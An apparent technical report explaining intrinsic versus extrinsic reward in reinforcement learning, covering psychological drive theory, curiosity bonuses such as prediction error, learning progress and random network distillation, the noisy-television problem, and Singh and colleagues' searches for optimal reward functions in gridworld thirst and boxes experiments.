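# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Reward, and How Agents Come to Have Reward Functions

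## Reward, agent and environment: what the terms mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives at every step, and the program gradually changes its behaviour to maximise the total over time. The same algorithms can be used to play backgammon or dispatch lifts. Only the reward function, the rule that produces the numbers, has to change from one task to the next.

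The algorithms don't specify where that rule comes from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, consider this both a strength, because the theory then covers rewards of any kind, and a weakness, because it puts off the question of what makes a reward function good and how an agent might come to have one. An engineer with a single task hardly faces this question, because she can write the rule herself, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The question is harder for animals, whose reward functions nobody wrote, and for machines that should learn useful skills before anyone knows which tasks they will face.

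The terms "extrinsic reward" and "intrinsic reward" come from psychology. Roughly, an extrinsic reward is a reward for reaching a particular result, and an intrinsic reward is a reward for an activity, such as exploring or playing, regardless of the result. Stated this roughly, the distinction is easy to confuse with two others, and telling them apart requires some more terms.

### A robot and a charger

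Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charger in cell 5. The robot's state is the cell it occupies. In a realistic case, the state would also include the battery level and anything else about the past that matters for the future. In each state the robot has two actions, a step left and a step right, though a step left from cell 1 just hits the wall and leaves it in place. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always step right" or "toss a coin". The reward function gives 1 for arriving at the charger and 0 for every other step, and the run ends on arrival.

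What the learner maximises is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

Here R(t+1) is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, a robot that always steps right has a return of 1 from cell 4, 0.9 from cell 3, 0.81 from cell 2 and about 0.73 from cell 1. Without the discount, a robot that took an hour to reach the charger would have the same return as one that went straight there.

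The value function assigns to each state the return the agent can expect from there under its policy. For the robot that always steps right, the values are the four numbers just given. For a robot that tosses a coin at every step, they are about 0.71, 0.47, 0.34 and 0.27, again from cell 4 down to cell 1. The reward function is the same for both robots, but the values differ because they depend on how the robot behaves afterwards.

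A new robot knows none of these numbers and has to estimate them. One common method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate for a state s each time the robot moves on to a next state s′ and receives a reward r:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α sets how much each correction changes an estimate. Suppose α is 0.5 and every estimate starts at zero. When the robot first reaches the charger, the estimate for cell 4 rises to 0.5. On the next run, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 still earns no reward, but cell 4 now has an estimate of 0.5, so the estimate for cell 3 rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Over further runs, the estimates for cells farther from the charger rise in the same way.

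Cell 4 now attracts the robot although the reward function gives no reward for being there. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues map psychologists' long-standing distinction between primary and secondary reward onto the theory. Primary reward is what the reward function gives. In an animal, it works through processes that evolution hard-wired because they affected reproduction. Secondary reward is the attraction a state acquires during the agent's life because it predicts primary reward, and it is based on the value function.

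Secondary reward can also fade. If someone unplugs the charger, so that arriving there earns 0, each arrival halves the estimate for cell 4. An estimate of 1 falls below 0.01 after seven arrivals. Psychologists call this extinction, and it is one of the better clues to the kind of reward that exploration is.

### Where the critic sits

The component that issues the reward goes by the name of critic. The usual textbook diagram puts it in the environment:

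```
+--------------- ENVIRONMENT ---------------+
|                                 [critic]  |
+-------------------------------------------+
     ^                |                |
  actions          states           rewards
     |                v                v
+------------------ AGENT ------------------+
```

This is fine as mathematics, because "environment" there means whatever the learner cannot change at will. But it misleads anyone who takes "agent" to mean the whole robot or animal, because it then implies that rewards come from the outside world, like a biscuit given to a dog.

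Barto, Singh and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, redrew the picture in 2004. They split the environment in two and moved the critic to the inner part:

```
+---------- EXTERNAL ENVIRONMENT -----------+
+-------------------------------------------+
     ^                |
  actions         sensations
     |                v
================ the organism ===============
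+---------- INTERNAL ENVIRONMENT -----------+
|                                 [critic]  |
+-------------------------------------------+
     ^                |                |
 decisions         states           rewards
     |                v                v
+------------------ AGENT ------------------+
=============================================
```

The organism now includes everything between the double lines, and the agent is only the part of it that learns. The agent makes decisions, and the body turns them into actions. The internal environment turns sensations from outside into the states and rewards from which the agent learns. In the robot, the internal environment contains the motors, the battery gauge and the few lines of code that convert a jump in the gauge into the number 1. The charger itself sends nothing to the agent. Barto and colleagues write, "The critic is in an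 animal's head". Even a pat or a word of praise is a stimulus that the internal environment has to convert into reward. The learning algorithms stay the same because the new diagram only adds structure to the old one.

The word "reward" has two senses. In everyday speech, and often in psychology, a reward is an object or event, such as a raisin or a charger. In reinforcement learning, it is a signal. In animals, neurons in the brain produce this signal. Below, "reward" means the signal unless the context clearly refers to the object or event.

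Once the critic is in the head, all of an animal's reward signals are internal, because the brain computes the reward for food and the reward for curiosity alike. Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards therefore can't be defined as those that come from outside and those that come from inside. Barto, Singh and Lewis call that definition tempting but reject it in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*. The source of the information behind the signal doesn't separate the two kinds of reward either. How rewarding food is depends on how full the animal already is, which is an internal fact, while the appeal of a puzzle depends partly on the puzzle, which is outside the animal.

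The terminology in this literature took a while to settle. Barto, Singh and Chentanez concluded from their diagram that all reward is intrinsic, and that extrinsic reward is the intrinsic reward that external events trigger directly. Five years later, Singh and colleagues drew nearly the same diagram and concluded that all rewards are *internal*. The later wording is better because, if every reward is called intrinsic, we need another way to distinguish the reward for eating from the reward for exploring.

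In a machine, the reward signal can come from more than one place, because an engineer can put the critic anywhere a cable or radio link reaches. This makes it easy to see that the two distinctions are independent. Suppose the robot also earns 0.1 for each cell it enters for the first time.

| | Extrinsic: reward for charging | Intrinsic: reward for exploring |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal: computed on board** | The battery gauge jumps, and the robot's own code issues 1 | The robot's stored map shows a new cell, and its code issues 0.1 |
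| **External: computed elsewhere** | A technician's computer detects the docked robot and transmits 1 | The same computer tracks the robot by ceiling camera and transmits 0.1 for a new cell |

Moving the critic from the robot to the technician's desk changes neither reward. An animal's critic is always inside the animal, so only the upper row applies to animals, and the difference between the columns still has to be explained there.

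### Hull's drives and Harlow's monkeys

Psychologists drew that difference while arguing about what moves animals to act. Clark Hull's drive theory was an influential answer in the 1940s. In this theory, a bodily deficit, such as a lack of food or water, sets up a drive that energises behaviour. Whatever behaviour reduces the drive becomes more likely in future. Stimuli that regularly precede the relief become rewarding too, by the same process that gave cell 4 its value. Hull held that every motive was either a primary drive or learned from one.

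The theory translates easily into reinforcement learning. If d is the charge missing from the robot's battery, the reward at each step can be the decrease in d. Singh and colleagues note that designers of artificial agents commonly do something similar, monitoring fuel or temperature and rewarding the learner for bringing the reading back into range.

Animals, however, also did things that met no bodily need. In 1950, Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without being given anything for solving them. He proposed a separate drive to manipulate objects, and the phrase "intrinsically motivated" seems to come from his paper. Other experimenters found that hungry rats would, under certain conditions, explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and that rats would cross electrified grids to reach somewhere new. Monkeys pressed a bar for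 the chance to look out of a window. Even eating did not fully fit the theory, since animals eagerly eat food that does nothing for their bodily needs and care about the texture and temperature of their food.

A follower of Hull could add exploration to the list of drives, but that would abandon the theory's central idea, that drives arise from bodily deficits. The more interesting reply is that exploration is a secondary reward. On this account, the animal once found food while exploring, and exploring took on some of the food's appeal.

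Two findings are evidence against this account. Children begin to explore very soon after birth, before exploration could have been paired with food or comfort as often as the account requires. The chance to explore also keeps motivating an animal without any fresh pairing, whereas a secondary reward fades unless the primary reward keeps following it, as the robot's estimate for cell 4 faded once the charger was dead. Daniel Berlyne, who studied curiosity for much of his career, said it seemed "less and less likely" that exploratory behaviour derived from hunger, thirst, pain and the rest. The second finding is probably the stronger, since the argument from infancy depends on how quickly a newborn can learn.

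Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) argue in *Beyond Reinforcement* that appealing to some unnoticed earlier reinforcement does not satisfactorily explain the behaviour. This seems right, because if the earlier reinforcement can be anything at all, no observation could count against the explanation. Barto, Singh and Chentanez claim only that exploration and manipulation are "not always" secondary. An animal that has often found food by exploring may well have a learned reason to explore in addition to the built-in one.

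Both sides in this dispute agreed that exploration is useful. A cautious explorer finds food more efficiently and knows where to run when a predator appears. They disagreed about whether an animal learns to value exploring during its lifetime or is born valuing it, and the evidence favours the second view. Singh and colleagues therefore class intrinsic reward as primary reward. It can also give rise to secondary rewards. For example, if the robot earns 0.1 for each new cell, a door that leads to unexplored corridors will acquire value just as cell 4 did.

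This defines intrinsic reward only by what it is not, so it leaves open which experiences provide it. Robert White, whose 1959 review brought together the case against drive theory, thought that animals need to affect their surroundings. Berlyne pointed to novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity, and guessed that moderate novelty pleases most because too much becomes unpleasant. Neither proposed a formula that one could program.

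### How psychologists and engineers use the words

The definitions now standard in psychology come from Ryan and Deci's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000). In the passage quoted in Simply Psychology's *Extrinsic vs. Intrinsic Motivation*, people are extrinsically motivated whenever they act "to attain some separable outcome", and intrinsically motivated when they do an activity because they enjoy it. For example, one person might read a book for a grade, while another reads it because it is interesting. This distinction does not depend on whether the motivation comes from inside or outside the person. Yet the same page also describes intrinsic motivation as coming from within and extrinsic motivation as coming from outside, which shows how easily the two distinctions are confused.

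In 1971, Edward Deci introduced an experimental measure of intrinsic motivation. He had 24 people work on spatial puzzles in three sessions. In the middle of each session, the experimenter made an excuse to leave the room for eight minutes, leaving magazines and more puzzles behind, and someone secretly timed how long each person kept working on puzzles. This time was the measure, since no pay was on offer and no one seemed to be watching. In the second session, one group received a dollar for each puzzle solved, and the other group was told nothing about money. No one was paid in the third session. The people who had been paid spent much less of their free time on the puzzles than they had in the first session, while the other group's time fell by less.

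Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence was weak. The effect was only marginally significant. A follow-up that used praise instead of money found no such loss of interest, but it again had a small sample and groups that differed from the start. Still, Deci's prediction was bold. Behaviourists expected payment to add to existing motivation, and they expected behaviour to return to its earlier level once payment stopped. Deci expected it to fall below that level.

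Machine learning has in effect sided with the behaviourists here, since it usually adds the two kinds of reward together. In an early example, *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek weighted an intrinsic reward against a task reward and varied the weight. Such a sum has no counterpart to Deci's effect, because removing the task reward leaves the intrinsic term unchanged. Barto and Şimşek worried about interference in the opposite direction. An intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, so the agent may pursue it at the expense of the task. For example, a robot that receives a reward of 0.1 for each new cell it visits may run its battery flat exploring a large enough building. One remedy they suggest is to make intrinsic rewards temporary. If each cell gives a reward only on the first visit, the intrinsic rewards eventually run out and the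 agent is again solving the original problem.

They also offered a definition for engineers, in which an extrinsic reward function is specific to one problem, while an intrinsic one should help an agent learn to solve a wide class of problems. The reward for new cells is intrinsic by this definition because it would be of some use in any building and for almost any errand. Later machine-learning papers tend to use the terms more loosely, calling the task reward "extrinsic" and any reward a designer adds to it "intrinsic", whatever its purpose.

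The rest of this report follows the narrower usage. Extrinsic reward is reward that defines the task or follows directly from what counts as success at it. Intrinsic reward is reward for an activity, such as exploring or handling objects, that is not itself success at the task. The two usages mostly agree, but they differ if, for example, the robot's owner dislikes scuffed paint and adds a penalty for scraping the walls. The penalty is intrinsic in the looser usage because it was added to the reward for charging, but extrinsic in the narrower one because keeping off the walls is part of the task. There will be cases in between, and Singh and colleagues came to hold that the two kinds differ only by degree, but the reward for charging and the reward for a new cell differ enough to need different names.

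## Rewards for novelty written by hand: the curious agent and the television

White and Berlyne had ideas about which experiences are rewarding in themselves, but a program needs a number at every step. The robot's 0.1 for each new cell is one such number. As in most later proposals, it depends on what the agent has already experienced as well as on where the agent is.

Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, sorted rewards of this sort into types. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* explains that knowledge-based rewards depend on how well the agent can model its environment, and competence-based rewards on how well it can achieve its goals. A robot might get a knowledge-based reward for being surprised by what is behind a door, and a competence-based one for getting better at opening doors. The formulas below are all broadly knowledge-based.

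### Four formulas

Engineers often call an intrinsic reward a bonus. The simplest bonus uses visit counts:

bonus = 1/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s. The first visit earns 1, the second about 0.71 and the hundredth 0.1. Some designers use 1/n(s), which falls faster. The bonus measures how rare a state is in the agent's experience. Counting visits works in a corridor of five cells, but a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 1.

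Another approach is to give the agent a world model, a program f that learns to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a. The bonus is the model's prediction error:

bonus = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

The bars stand for the size of the model's error, the distance between its prediction and what happened. In ordinary surroundings the model improves with experience, so the bonus shrinks and the agent explores elsewhere.

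Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had proposed a reward of this kind, soon saw a flaw in it. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, suggested rewarding the model's improvement instead. This is learning progress:

bonus = (expected error before learning) − (expected error after learning)

The agent gets no reward when its model is not improving, even if the model is badly wrong. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) equates how interesting something is with the steepness of the learning curve.

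Random network distillation came much later, from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. It uses two neural networks. The target network g has random weights that never change, and the predictor network ĝ learns to reproduce the target's output on each observation x that the agent makes:

bonus = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The target's output is arbitrary and serves only to give the predictor something to learn. The predictor does better on observations that resemble its training data. To check this, the inventors trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros, with varying numbers of some other digit. The more examples of the other digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit. The bonus therefore measures unfamiliarity, as a visit count does, but doesn't require observations to repeat exactly.

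### Learning skills in a playroom

A bonus for surprise can do more than make an agent move around. In 2004, Singh and colleagues built a simulated playroom containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks, one that turned music on and one that turned it off. The agent had an eye, a hand and a marker, which it could move between objects, and it could act on an object when its eye and hand were both on it. The designers decided in advance that changes in light and sound were "salient", meaning worth noticing whatever the task.

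When a salient event first happened, the agent started to learn an option for it. An option is something like a subroutine: it has conditions for starting, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping. The agent also learned a model of each option, which gave the probability P that the event would occur. Singh and colleagues set the intrinsic reward for an event at

reward = τ[1 − P(s′|s)]

where τ is a constant. An event to which the model gave a probability of 0.2 earned 0.8τ, and one to which it gave 0.95 earned only 0.05τ. After a few surprises from the light switch, the agent kept returning to it. The repetition improved both the skill and the prediction, so the reward faded and the agent got "bored" and went on to something else.

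The agent learned the easy skills first and used them in the harder ones. The monkey cried out only if the room was dark, the music was on and the bell rang. Making this happen from scratch took 14 steps, including turning the light on to find the right block and then turning it off. An agent that could already work the light, the music and the bell had much less to learn. In another test, the only extrinsic reward was for making the monkey cry out. Over 100 repetitions, an agent that also had the intrinsic rewards learned the task much more easily, on average, than one that didn't.

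The agent could learn to predict every salient event in the playroom. If a lamp had flickered at random, P would never have reached 1.

### Why noise keeps earning reward

Adding two screens to the robot's corridor illustrates the difficulty. The screen in cell 2 is always white, and the one in cell 4 turns black or white at random at every step. White counts as 1 and black as 0. The robot predicts what each screen will show, starting from 0.5 for both, and its bonus is the squared prediction error.

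The agent's first look at the white screen earns a reward of 0.25. If each look moves the prediction halfway to the right answer, the next two looks earn about 0.06 and 0.02, and the reward soon falls to almost nothing. With a discount rate of 0.9, the return from staring at this screen is about 0.32.

In front of the random screen, the best prediction is 0.5, since any other guess is worse on average, but it is still off by 0.5 whichever colour appears. The robot therefore earns 0.25 at every step for ever, and the return is 2.5. Learning spreads this value to the cells on the way to the random screen, just as it did with the charger. Further learning doesn't reduce the error, because the model is already as good as it can be.

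Error that more data would remove is called epistemic, and error due to chance is called aleatoric. Prediction error includes both, but learning progress should separate them. At the random screen, the expected error is 0.25 both before and after learning, so the bonus is zero. At the white screen, the bonus is positive while the robot is learning and then disappears. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), Schmidhuber made the same point about babies and scientists, who lose interest both in what they can predict and in what seems likely to stay unpredictable.

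The reward should track improvement in the expected error, not in the error on an observation the robot has already seen. Suppose the robot sees white at the random screen and moves its prediction from 0.5 to 0.55. If it then tests itself on the same observation, its squared error has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.20, even though the next colour is as unpredictable as before. Schmidhuber's system instead had a second network that learned how large the world model's errors tended to be, and the reward came from changes in that estimate. In a partly random world of 100 states, the error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

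### Fifty-four environments and a television

Measuring progress took a lot of computing, though, and some of the most ambitious experiments of the 2010s went back to prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) made it the agents' only reward in most of their 54 environments. The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two versions of a maze.

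Predicting every pixel worked badly, so the agents predicted a shorter list of numbers, or features, that a network computed from each image. Some agents used a network with random weights. Others used inverse-dynamics features, an idea from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), in which the network learns to guess which action the agent took between two successive images. These features should leave out anything the agent can't affect.

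The designers also hid the signal that a game was over. Otherwise an agent could learn simply to stay alive, which is enough for a high score in some games.

The agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those with random features did so in 70%. In Mario, an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies eventually grew long enough to break the game's emulator.

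These results are striking for agents that never saw a score, but random play is easy to beat, and in a few games the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggested that the agents succeeded because people design games so that players who look for new things make progress. A curious agent also avoids dying, because dying usually returns it to the start, which it already knows well.

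Agents in the maze received an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the last of nine rooms. Agents with only this reward never found the room in any trial, while agents that also had the curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Inverse-dynamics features helped little here, presumably because the agent could now affect the picture.

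The same problem appeared without a television in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. The game was set to sometimes repeat the player's previous action at random. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for one with random network distillation. The average human score was 4,753.

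Random network distillation avoids this trap because the target's output depends only on what the agent sees now, and both rooms soon become familiar. But Burda and colleagues found that the method didn't help with long-range planning. To finish the first level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them for immediate rewards, and it rarely did.

### Exploration rewards since 2025

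The television is still a problem. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) called robust exploration under noise an open problem and returned to rewarding learning progress. Their method uses a second network to estimate the average error of the previous version of the world model, and the bonus is this estimate minus the current version's error. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that comparing single errors instead can give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something.

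One test of learning progress used a simulated car in a valley, with an extra action that replaced the car's readings with random numbers. The agent covered 76.5% of the possible states without this action and 67.0% with it, while curiosity based on inverse dynamics fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. Four of the six rival methods covered more than learning progress when there was no noise. Learning progress came first when the noise was added, but the next best method covered 61.0%, and the gap between them was smaller than the variation between runs. Learning progress seems to have made the agent less vulnerable to noise, though not a better explorer in general.

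Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, took a slightly different approach. If you add up all the improvements a model will ever make on one prediction, the intermediate errors cancel, which leaves the error now minus the error at the end of training. Their bonus is therefore

bonus = (current error) − b(s, a)

where b is a second network's estimate of the error that will remain. Setting b to zero gives plain prediction error. Setting it to the error just after one update, on the same observation, gives a one-step version of learning progress.

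They compared the formulas in a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how badly the world model predicted the fixed patterns, averaging over five runs:

| Bonus | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the patterns | 6.84 |
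| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to grid position | 2.22 |
| Current error minus estimated final error | 1.86 |

Several of the classic bonuses did worse than no bonus. Random network distillation failed when applied to the patterns because random patterns never become familiar. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result for one-step learning progress to its use of a single noisy error to estimate the error that will remain, which is close to the problem described above. They say visit counts did poorly because the agent visited cells whether or not it could learn them. The random walk did that too, so something else must also have gone wrong. The grid had no walls inside it, which made it easy for the random walk. It is unknown whether the new bonus works outside such a small world.

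Other recent work fixes flaws in particular bonus formulas. For example, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target network's outputs from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

### Why reward any of this?

A better formula for curiosity doesn't explain why an agent should be curious. Schmidhuber defined curiosity as the desire to improve a model of the environment. Rewarding learning progress follows naturally from that definition, but the definition doesn't show that a better model is worth having. In the playroom, the designers chose the salient events, and Singh and colleagues admitted that surprise at such events couldn't account for what makes many forms of exploration and manipulation "interesting".

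A bonus can also keep driving behavior after it stops being useful. Once the agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The bonus rewards rare moments whether or not they lead to anything useful, and Burda and colleagues suspected that the agent sought out these dangerous moments because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience.

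The usual justification for rewarding novelty is that curiosity is useful later. According to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, curiosity gives an animal no immediate selective advantage but lets it acquire skills that do. If this is right, whether a bonus is good depends on the agent's whole lifetime and the world it lives in. Seeking out prediction errors might serve an animal well in a forest but badly in a room full of televisions. A designer who writes the formula by hand has to guess which of these environments the agent's world will resemble.

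## Reward functions found by searching for fitness: the thirst and boxes experiments

The designers of the playroom and the maze chose what to reward. In 2009, Singh and colleagues proposed using a search to choose instead. They listed many possible reward functions, had simulated agents learn with each one over a lifetime, and kept the one whose agents did best. They specified no task reward in advance, so the search had to find even the reward for eating.

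### What makes a reward function optimal

We are comparing reward functions, so we need a measure other than reward to decide which agents "did best". This measure is the fitness function, F. It maps the history h of an agent's whole life, meaning everything the agent observed and did, to one number, such as the number of meals it ate. The agent doesn't need to see this number, because it learns only from reward.

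The definition also needs a particular agent A, including its learning algorithm and settings, a set R of reward functions that A could use, and a probability distribution P over the environments A might live in. An optimal reward function is then

r⋆ = arg max 𝔼[F(h)], over all r in R

The expectation 𝔼 averages over environments drawn from P and, within each environment, over the histories that A might produce while learning from r. The "arg max" is the reward function with the highest average.

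Suppose a company ships the same delivery robot to many buildings. P describes how common each floor plan is, and fitness is the number of parcels a robot delivers in its first month. R contains every combination of a reward for charging, a reward for delivering and a bonus for entering a new cell. The optimal reward function is the combination that leads the robots to deliver the most parcels on average. The bonus of 0.1 per new cell might turn out to be too small, too large or not worth having.

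The definition puts few limits on what A, F and P can be, but it requires R to include the fitness-based reward function, which translates fitness into reward as directly as possible. If fitness is the number of children an animal has, this function gives 1 for each birth and 0 otherwise, so the rewards over a lifetime add up to the animal's fitness.

Finding r⋆ involves one search inside another. For each reward function, the outer search draws an environment, runs a newborn agent in it for a whole life and records the agent's fitness, then repeats this with other environments and takes the average. The inner search is the agent's learning during a single life. Singh and colleagues used Q-learning, which is related to the temporal-difference method and keeps an estimate for each action in each state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability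 ε it acts at random. The experimenters tried several values of ε and of the step size α with every reward function and counted only the best result for each, so no reward function scored poorly merely because the learning settings didn't suit it.

They expected the two searches to pick up different things. If water is useful in every environment, the outer search can build a liking for water into the reward function. If the water is in the north-west corner of only one environment, a reward for going north-west would mislead most other agents, so each agent has to learn the location for itself and store it in its value function.

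### A world with food and water

The first test took place in a grid of 36 cells. Walls with gaps divided the grid into four rooms of nine cells each. Food was always available in one corner and water in another. Their locations varied at random between lives but stayed the same within a life. The agent could move in four directions, eat or drink, though a move sometimes failed and left it where it was.

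Eating worked only at the food, and only when the agent wasn't thirsty. It left the agent sated for one step, and each sated step added 1 to fitness. Drinking at the water ended the agent's thirst, which then returned with probability 0.1 at each step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but an agent that never drank could not keep eating.

Some layouts were much harder than others. If the food was five steps from the water, an agent that drank and walked straight to the food had about a 60% chance of arriving before it was thirsty again. At the longest distances, with walls in the way, the chance was about 20%.

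The reward depended on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so four numbers defined a reward function. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of numbers between −1 and 1, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Sated** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most, because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. Being thirsty as well as hungry lowers the reward by 0.04 per step. Singh and colleagues called this difference the thirst penalty and compared the best fitness they found at each penalty size. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties gave higher fitness than no penalty.

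A penalty for thirst helps because drinking then raises the reward immediately, from −0.05 to −0.01. A fitness-based reward function gives the same reward in all hungry states, so drinking doesn't change the reward. The agent has to drink, cross the grid and eat before thirst returns, and it has to do this many times before the value of the meal spreads back to the water, as the charger's value did along the corridor.

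If not being thirsty is too attractive, though, the agent has little reason to leave the water. Under some of the reward functions, agents spent far more of their lives free of thirst than under the best one, but they ate too seldom. A reward function written by hand can go wrong in the same way. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write reward functions for a modified version of this world. One participant gave a reward of 0.5 for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. When the food and water were far apart, the best policy under this reward function was to stay hungry and keep drinking.

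After a lifetime with the reward function found by the search, an agent typically went back and forth between the food and the water. Its policy was still mostly random in the rooms it seldom visited. The agent drank because of its reward function, but it had learned the route.

### Why the simplest reward does so badly

Singh and colleagues distinguished two kinds of fitness-based reward function. The simple kind gives a positive reward when the agent is sated and 0 otherwise. The more general kind can use any two numbers as long as the one for being sated is higher, such as 0.5 for being sated and −0.01 for being hungry. The simple kind did very badly in the thirst world and fell far behind the best reward function in the later boxes world.

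Subtracting the same amount from every reward changes how the agent learns, but it doesn't change which policy is best. If life goes on indefinitely and γ is 0.99, taking 0.01 off the reward at every step lowers the return of every policy by 0.01/(1 − 0.99), which is 1.

Each agent started with random estimates between −0.001 and 0.001. If it earns 0 until its first meal, these estimates barely change. The agent follows whatever pattern they happen to form, perhaps stepping back and forth between two cells, and gets somewhere new only through its occasional random actions. If it earns −0.01 for every hungry step, an action it has just tried looks worse than one it hasn't. With a step size of 0.5, for instance, the estimate for the tried action falls to about −0.005, so the agent tries something else next time and explores systematically without being rewarded for exploring.

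Starting values like these are optimistic. Being hungry forever, at a reward of −0.01 per step, has a value of −1, but the agent's initial estimates are about 0, so it keeps trying new actions until experience lowers them.

In Q-learning, subtracting 0.01 from every reward has exactly the same effect as raising every starting estimate by 1. An engineer could therefore fix the simple reward function's poor results by raising the starting estimates. Those results are mainly evidence that the starting values were wrong for it, so the general kind of fitness-based reward is the fairer comparison. The best reward function in the thirst world outperformed both.

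### Boxes that are empty for half a lifetime

The boxes experiment used the same grid but replaced the food and water with two boxes, in any two of the four corners. The agent could open a closed box when standing at it. The box was then half-open for one step and fully open after that. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped once the box was fully open, so the agent had to eat during the half-open step. At each step, an open box had a 0.1 probability of closing again with new food inside. Each meal added 1 to fitness and left the agent sated for one step.

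The reward could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on the agent's location. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions of this form under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and there was food throughout. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The step condition was meant to resemble childhood, when an animal can play but can't yet do anything that counts towards fitness.

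The best reward functions, with the best fitness-based ones for comparison, were as follows:

| State of the agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
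| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

All four reward functions make eating rewarding. The two best ones also reward the agent for opening a box. In the constant condition, a hungry agent earns 0.1 or 0.2 when a box is half-open and slightly less than 0 in every other state. In the step condition, it earns −0.01 when a box is half-open, which is 0.04 more than it earns in any other state. Learning depends on such differences, so −0.01 works as a reward.

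In the step condition, an agent with the fitness-based reward earns −0.01 in every state for 10,000 steps, so all its value estimates sink towards −1. Even if it has opened many boxes, it has not learned to prefer going to a box over going to an empty corner. When food appears, it still has to learn that it can eat by opening boxes.

With the best reward function, the agent opens boxes from the beginning because this makes its reward a little less negative. Opening a box gains value first, then the cells next to the boxes, then the routes to them. By step 10,000, the agent has learned where both boxes are and how to reach them, and it only has to learn to eat. Singh and colleagues, who reported the experiment more fully in 2010, found that agents with this reward function gained fitness at a nearly constant rate from the moment food appeared. Agents with the fitness-based reward function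 started slowly and sped up as they learned.

This works because the reward for half-open boxes doesn't fade. A visit-count bonus of 1/√n would shrink to about 0.06 by step 10,000 if the agent spread its time evenly over the 36 cells, and it wouldn't favour the corners with boxes over the other corners.

The same gap of 0.04 appeared in the thirst experiment. This match may mean little, because both gaps are the difference between −0.05 and −0.01, and the searches considered only certain numbers. Singh and colleagues chose the numbers for the boxes experiment after trying various reward functions in that world.

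### Running between the boxes or waiting at one

Agents with the best reward function ran back and forth between the boxes, whereas those with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited at one box for it to close. This may be because, as the table shows, the best reward function gives an agent more reward for eating while the other box is open than while it is closed. If the other box is open, the agent has probably just been there. With a few other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they ate less often as a result.

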